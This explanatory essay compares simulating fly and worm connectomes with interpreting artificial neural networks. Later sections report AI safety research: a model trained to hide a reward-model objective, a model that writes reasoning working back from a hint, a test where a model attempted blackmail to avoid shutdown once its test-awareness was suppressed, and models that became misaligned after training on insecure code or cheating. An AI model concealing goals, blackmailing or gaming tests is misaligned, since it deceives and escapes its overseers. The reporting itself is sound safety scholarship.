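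These errors also affected learning. The researchers trained the flies to avoid a smell by weakening certain synapses whenever a simulated punishment signal was on. Afterwards, none of the 20 flies approached the smell. But the flies came to avoid it just as much when they were punished without the smell present, because their Kenyon cells were firing anyway. Only the version with the reduced synapses learned to connect the smell with the punishment. The 95% in the arenas came from the original version, in which most Kenyon cells responded to everything.

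### Claims to have uploaded a fly

Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, had already released a video in March 2026 of a virtual fly walking around a sandpit, looking for pieces of banana and occasionally stopping to groom itself, beside a brain-shaped display of flickering dots. In a follow-up post, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive (Andregg, 2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for a model that used only the connections, their synapse counts and signs, and simple spiking neurons. Barrientos wrote in *Scientists Upload Complete Fruit Fly Brain to Digital Body* that the fly walked and groomed exactly like a living one.

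Andregg credits Shiu's model, and one of that paper's authors has since joined Eon. The 91% matches the share of Shiu and colleagues' 164 predictions that proved right. If the figure comes from there, it measures how well a simulated brain without a body predicted the effects of stimulating or silencing particular neurons, not how closely a virtual fly behaves like a real one.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay written within weeks of the video, asked how the brain model could control the legs when it seemed to have no nerve cord. Eon then explained that it had combined existing models of the brain and the body. According to the essay, this explanation made neuroscientists object more strongly, and some accused the company of gross misrepresentation. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and had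 advised Eon, said his most important advice had been not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed definitions and measures of success before anyone makes such claims.

The digital sphinx appeared about two weeks after Eon's announcement, and The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* covered both. Eon could answer some of the doubts by running the checks that Minnick and colleagues ran on their own model. It could shuffle the wiring, or replace the brain's output with a constant, and see whether the fly still finds the banana.

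## Artificial neural networks: every weight known

Everyone who has simulated a worm or a fly has had to guess at something the wiring diagram leaves out. Simulating an artificial neural network requires no such guesses, because its weights and architecture are the whole system. Yet the engineers who train large networks still can't predict how the networks will respond to an unfamiliar input.

Neuroscientists had noticed the parallel by 2015, when *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* pointed out that people who train an artificial network know all its connections, its learning rule and every example it has learned from. The paper uses this to discuss what it would mean to understand such a circuit, and how few measurements would be enough.

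### Who makes the comparison

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) used artificial networks to make an argument about brains. They wrote that researchers can have "a complete description of the network and its computations" and still be unable to say how it tells a cat from a dog. They suspected that the problem was compressibility, or how briefly a skill can be described. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without losing, although 255,168 games are possible, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go as well as a trained network does.

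Lillicrap and Kording think recognising everyday objects is more like Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from one another. Balloons, for instance, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. No formula generates these facts, so a network that relies on them has to store them, and a full account of the network would have to list them. By contrast, fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people understand that code. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend that neuroscientists study how brains develop and learn, and worry less about the connections that learning produces.

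Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was more hopeful. "Not only do you have the connectome, you have the weights!" he wrote in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), which lists reasons why artificial networks are easier to study than brains. He can record every unit's response to millions of inputs without noise, switch any unit off, and study the same network as his colleagues. Some networks also contain many copies of each unit, much as the fly's visual system repeats its columns, so there are fewer distinct units to study. Olah counts about 1,000 in the early layers of one image-recognition network, compared with some 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain.

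Lillicrap and Kording said that a good enough description would let people write networks directly, without training them. Nick Cammarata and colleagues later did this for a large part of an image network, rewriting it from scratch and splicing it into the original. Nobody has come close to doing it for a whole language model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compares training to evolution, since both are simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms. It also compares the researchers' tools to a microscope and a wiring diagram. The researchers hope that patient description will work for artificial networks as it did for cells.

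Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, use a comparison with biology to show how little anyone understands AI models. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they say that biochemists understand organs far better than AI researchers understand their models, even though no biochemist can read out the position of every atom. They attribute this partly to biology being older and better funded, but also take it as a sign that AI models are hard to understand.

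### A network small enough to read

A very small network shows the difference between being able to run something and being able to say what it does. This one takes two positive numbers, x and y. Three units each apply the rule that turns negative totals into zero, and a fourth adds up the results:

a = max(0, x − y)
b = max(0, y − x)
c = max(0, x + y − 100)
output = a + b + c

| x | y | a | b | c | Output |
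|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The last row shows that the network doesn't always subtract. Someone who tried a thousand pairs of numbers below 50 would get the difference between them every time, and might reasonably conclude that it does. Running the network shows what it outputs for 70 and 70, but only if somebody thinks to try that pair.

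Reading the weights is better here because it gives a rule for every pair of positive numbers, including pairs nobody has tried. Unit c stays at zero until the two numbers add up to more than 100. If the sum is 100 or less, the output is the difference between the numbers. If the sum is more than 100, the output is 100 less than twice the larger number.

It was easy to find because there were few cases to check. Each unit is either on or off, a and b are never on together, and the network reduces to one simple formula for each combination. With enough inputs, 300 such units could have 2^300 on-off combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Many of these would behave alike, so a short summary might still exist, but nobody could find it by checking every combination.

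Testing has the same problem. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts. An engineer who fixes the random numbers that chatbots use to vary their wording can compute the model's response to any one of these prompts exactly, apart from small rounding differences between machines. But the engineer has no way to know which prompts are like 70 and 70.

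### Tracing a circuit

The units of a language model are much harder to label than a, b and c, because most of them respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have units, so each concept is spread over many units and each unit helps represent many concepts.

To get around this, Anthropic's researchers built a "replacement model", described in the companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a second network to imitate part of the original model using components called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or rhyming. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. For a given prompt, they drew a graph showing which features influenced which others in producing the next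 word. They then tested the graph by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model produced "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route only partly explained the answer.

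Another graph showed that the model's written reasoning didn't match how it had reached its answer. The researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, by 5, and told it that somebody had got 4 by hand. The model wrote out a calculation that arrived at 4. According to the graph, it had started from the 4 and divided by 5 to get a cosine of 0.8. If so, a different hint should produce a different cosine, and when the researchers changed the hint, the working consistently changed to match. On an easier problem that the model could solve, it kept to the right answer whatever the hint. A sceptical reader might have predicted both results without a graph, but the graph also showed the intermediate steps, and suppressing those steps changed the answer.

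The researchers say their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, and they published the cases that worked. They say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The graphs also don't explain attention, the process by which a model moves information from one word to another. In the cosine example, the graphs show what the model did with the hint but not why it used the hint.

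The figure of a quarter of prompts therefore doesn't measure prediction. Nobody has used such graphs to forecast a model's answers to thousands of new prompts and compared the score with that of a person who knows the model well. Shiu's fly model and Creamer's worm model underwent that kind of test.

### The hidden objective

Auditing gives a clearer test, because auditors either find the problem or they don't. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model an objective and trained it not to reveal that objective. They first trained it on fictional documents about reward models, the separate networks that score a language model's answers during training. The documents claimed that reward models have odd biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. The team then trained the language model to write answers that fit some of these biases and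 penalised it for mentioning them.

The model then acted on reward-model preferences that were described in its training text but that it had not been trained to satisfy. For example, it ended poems with a verse about the poem itself about 85% of the time. It had apparently learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, without saying what they had done to it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

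The three winning teams had the model's weights and training data, which the fourth lacked. The result therefore doesn't show how much each advantage helped, though it is often described as a success for looking inside models. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success "relied heavily" on access to samples of the training data. Some of those documents described the tastes outright, so a team could find them by searching for the right words. For most commercial models, outsiders have neither the weights nor the data.

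Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model's features, already knowing what to look for. One feature represented the fictional research on reward models. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, on varied subjects. When they removed the conversation format and kept the same sentences, it was active in only one, a request for a poem. The training had tied the objective to the role of assistant, which surprised the researchers. Suppressing this group of features cut the chance of the extra verse from about 48% to 12% in one example. In another, the model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient for soup. It produced that answer mostly through routes that bypassed these features, but suppressing them still changed the answer to "vegetables".

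### Words the model might say

In July 2026 Anthropic published a simpler way to read a model's internal state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a method that looks for the words a given pattern of activity makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

At each layer, a model holds a long list of numbers, h, for each token of the text. The researchers made tiny changes to h mathematically, calculated how much each one changed the list at the final layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This gives a table J for each layer. Another table, W, which is part of the model, turns the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores are

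scores = W × J × h

Suppose h contains only two numbers, and that on average raising the first by 1 adds 2 to the score for "spider", while raising the second by 1 subtracts 1. If h is (3, 1), the score is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. The researchers calculate a score this way for every token and read off the tokens with the highest scores.

Given the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 give a high score to "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider component of h for the ant component, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on a smaller model.

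These word components account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but complicated reasoning depends on them. In the harshest version of the experiment, removing the strongest components reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, though the model could still judge grammar, classify opinions and find answers in a text.

Other abilities hardly use them. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Someone reading only the words would have predicted the wrong language for the continuation.

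Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to make a prediction that few people would have made without it. If a model uses the same components for reasoning it doesn't write out as for the text it writes, then training it to write something in one situation should change its behaviour in situations where it writes nothing of the kind. They trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in the same contexts when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new components mostly undid the improvement. This is the best evidence in the paper that the account describes something real.

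Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these components to thoughts that people can describe and control, such as a mental image, rather than to the unnoticed adjustments people make to stay upright. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face explainer that reproduces a small example on an openly available model, says the results don't settle whether a model has experiences.

### Auditing with the words

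Gurnee and colleagues ran their method on the model with the hidden objective. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-scoring tokens even on questions such as 17 times 23. Neither word was in the top 25 for any prompt in a version without the objective. An auditor who saw those words on an arithmetic question would have had a good clue to the objective, although the researchers knew beforehand which two words to count.

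In another test, Sonnet 4.5 was given a fictional scenario in which it has access to a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. But words such as "fake" and "fictional" had high scores while it read the emails, and in 71% of runs it wrote that the scenario was a test. When the researchers removed the components for such words, it wrote this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

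Rerunning the original test would not have led an auditor to suspect this, because the score was already perfect. The 7% isn't an estimate of what the model would do in a real company, since removing components may disrupt other things too. But the experiment shows that the original score depended partly on the model recognising the test. Only someone able to alter the model's internal activity could have run this experiment.

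The researchers don't claim that all misbehaviour would show up in these words. As with the Spanish passage, a model might carry out a well-practised behaviour without using them.

### Surprises found by testing

Many of the most important discoveries about neural networks have come from running them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a researcher who forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday and came back to find that a network which had seemed only to memorise its examples had suddenly become good at new ones. Researchers call this grokking. They could have inspected every weight halfway through training, but nobody knew there was anything to look for.

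Emergent misalignment is a more troubling case. Jan Betley and colleagues took well-behaved language models and trained them further on examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention the holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that the models wrote insecure code and also began giving toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a model from Alibaba's Qwen series. On a selected set of questions, GPT-4o gave such answers about a fifth of the time.

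Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The code alone therefore can't explain the change. A plausible explanation is that the model learned something general about what kind of assistant would secretly hand over bad code.

Before publishing, Betley's team showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Asking beforehand avoids people claiming afterwards that they already knew, although rating a list isn't the same as making a forecast.

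This poses a difficulty for Lillicrap and Kording's advice to study learning instead of its products. Betley's team knew the training examples and procedure, which Lillicrap and Kording find easiest to understand, but the researchers the team consulted still didn't expect the result.

Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI compared a model's internal features before and after such training. They found one, linked to morally dubious characters in the model's training texts, that strongly influenced the bad behaviour. They could strengthen or weaken the behaviour by adjusting this feature. Interpretability therefore provided part of a mechanism, but only after ordinary testing had revealed the behaviour.

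The method used by Gurnee and colleagues might give early warning of misalignment. They tried it on a similar model, which other researchers had trained on documents about cheating in programming tasks and then on the tasks themselves. The model learned to cheat and became broadly misaligned. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" scored highly at the start of its replies to ordinary coding requests, including one for a program to check credit card numbers. These words already scored highly after the model was trained on the documents, before it was trained on the tasks. But they may partly reflect the subject of those documents, and Gurnee and colleagues chose their list of suspicious words knowing what they were looking for.

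### The dispute over mechanisms

Hardly any specialist thinks the problem is solved. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models, and later told the UK Parliament the same. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. The serious disagreement is about whether looking for mechanisms is worth the effort.

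Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that complex systems can rarely be reduced to mechanisms a person can follow, and that a model that fills a large hard drive is unlikely to be an exception. They would prefer that researchers work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across the whole network, such as those associated with honesty, rather than studying individual parts.

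Some evidence supports them. In 2023 a DeepMind team worked out how a large model called Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions, but their explanation held only partly when they replaced A, B, C and D with other letters. In March 2025 Nanda's group reported that features were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler statistical classifier trained on the same internal activity. By the end of that year the group had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on practical problems where it could measure progress. At about the same time, Leo Gao of OpenAI argued for keeping the more ambitious goal.

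Lillicrap and Kording's point about compressibility also supports Hendrycks and Hiscott, at least against anyone who hopes for a complete account short enough to read. It is a much weaker objection to partial accounts. A reader needs to understand only when unit c turns on to know that the tiny network subtracts whenever its inputs add up to 100 or less. Similarly, Chalfie's account of the worm's touch neurons explained one response without explaining the rest of the animal.

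Yudkowsky and Soares describe how a partial explanation of an error helped to correct it. Many language models used to say that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that when a small model made this mistake, the active parts included some that usually respond to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly.

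Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but pointed out that the same repair would be trivial in a five-line program. He and Soares contrast language models with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, whose engineers could say what every number in it meant. They guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to where it needs to be. They don't explain these figures, and the range is so wide that it mainly expresses pessimism. Still, they have long wanted more money for the field, so they object to its pace rather than its purpose.

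Lindsey and colleagues are more hopeful, but they warn that their method would very probably miss important problems. A partial account is good for confirming that a particular mechanism exists and much less good for showing that no dangerous one does. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden objective, and uses a method that finds such objectives a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the remaining chance is

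(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) = 7.7%

A method that found nine out of ten would bring the chance down to 1.1%. Nobody knows the detection rate for the objectives that matter most, because researchers have mainly tested their tools on objectives they planted themselves.
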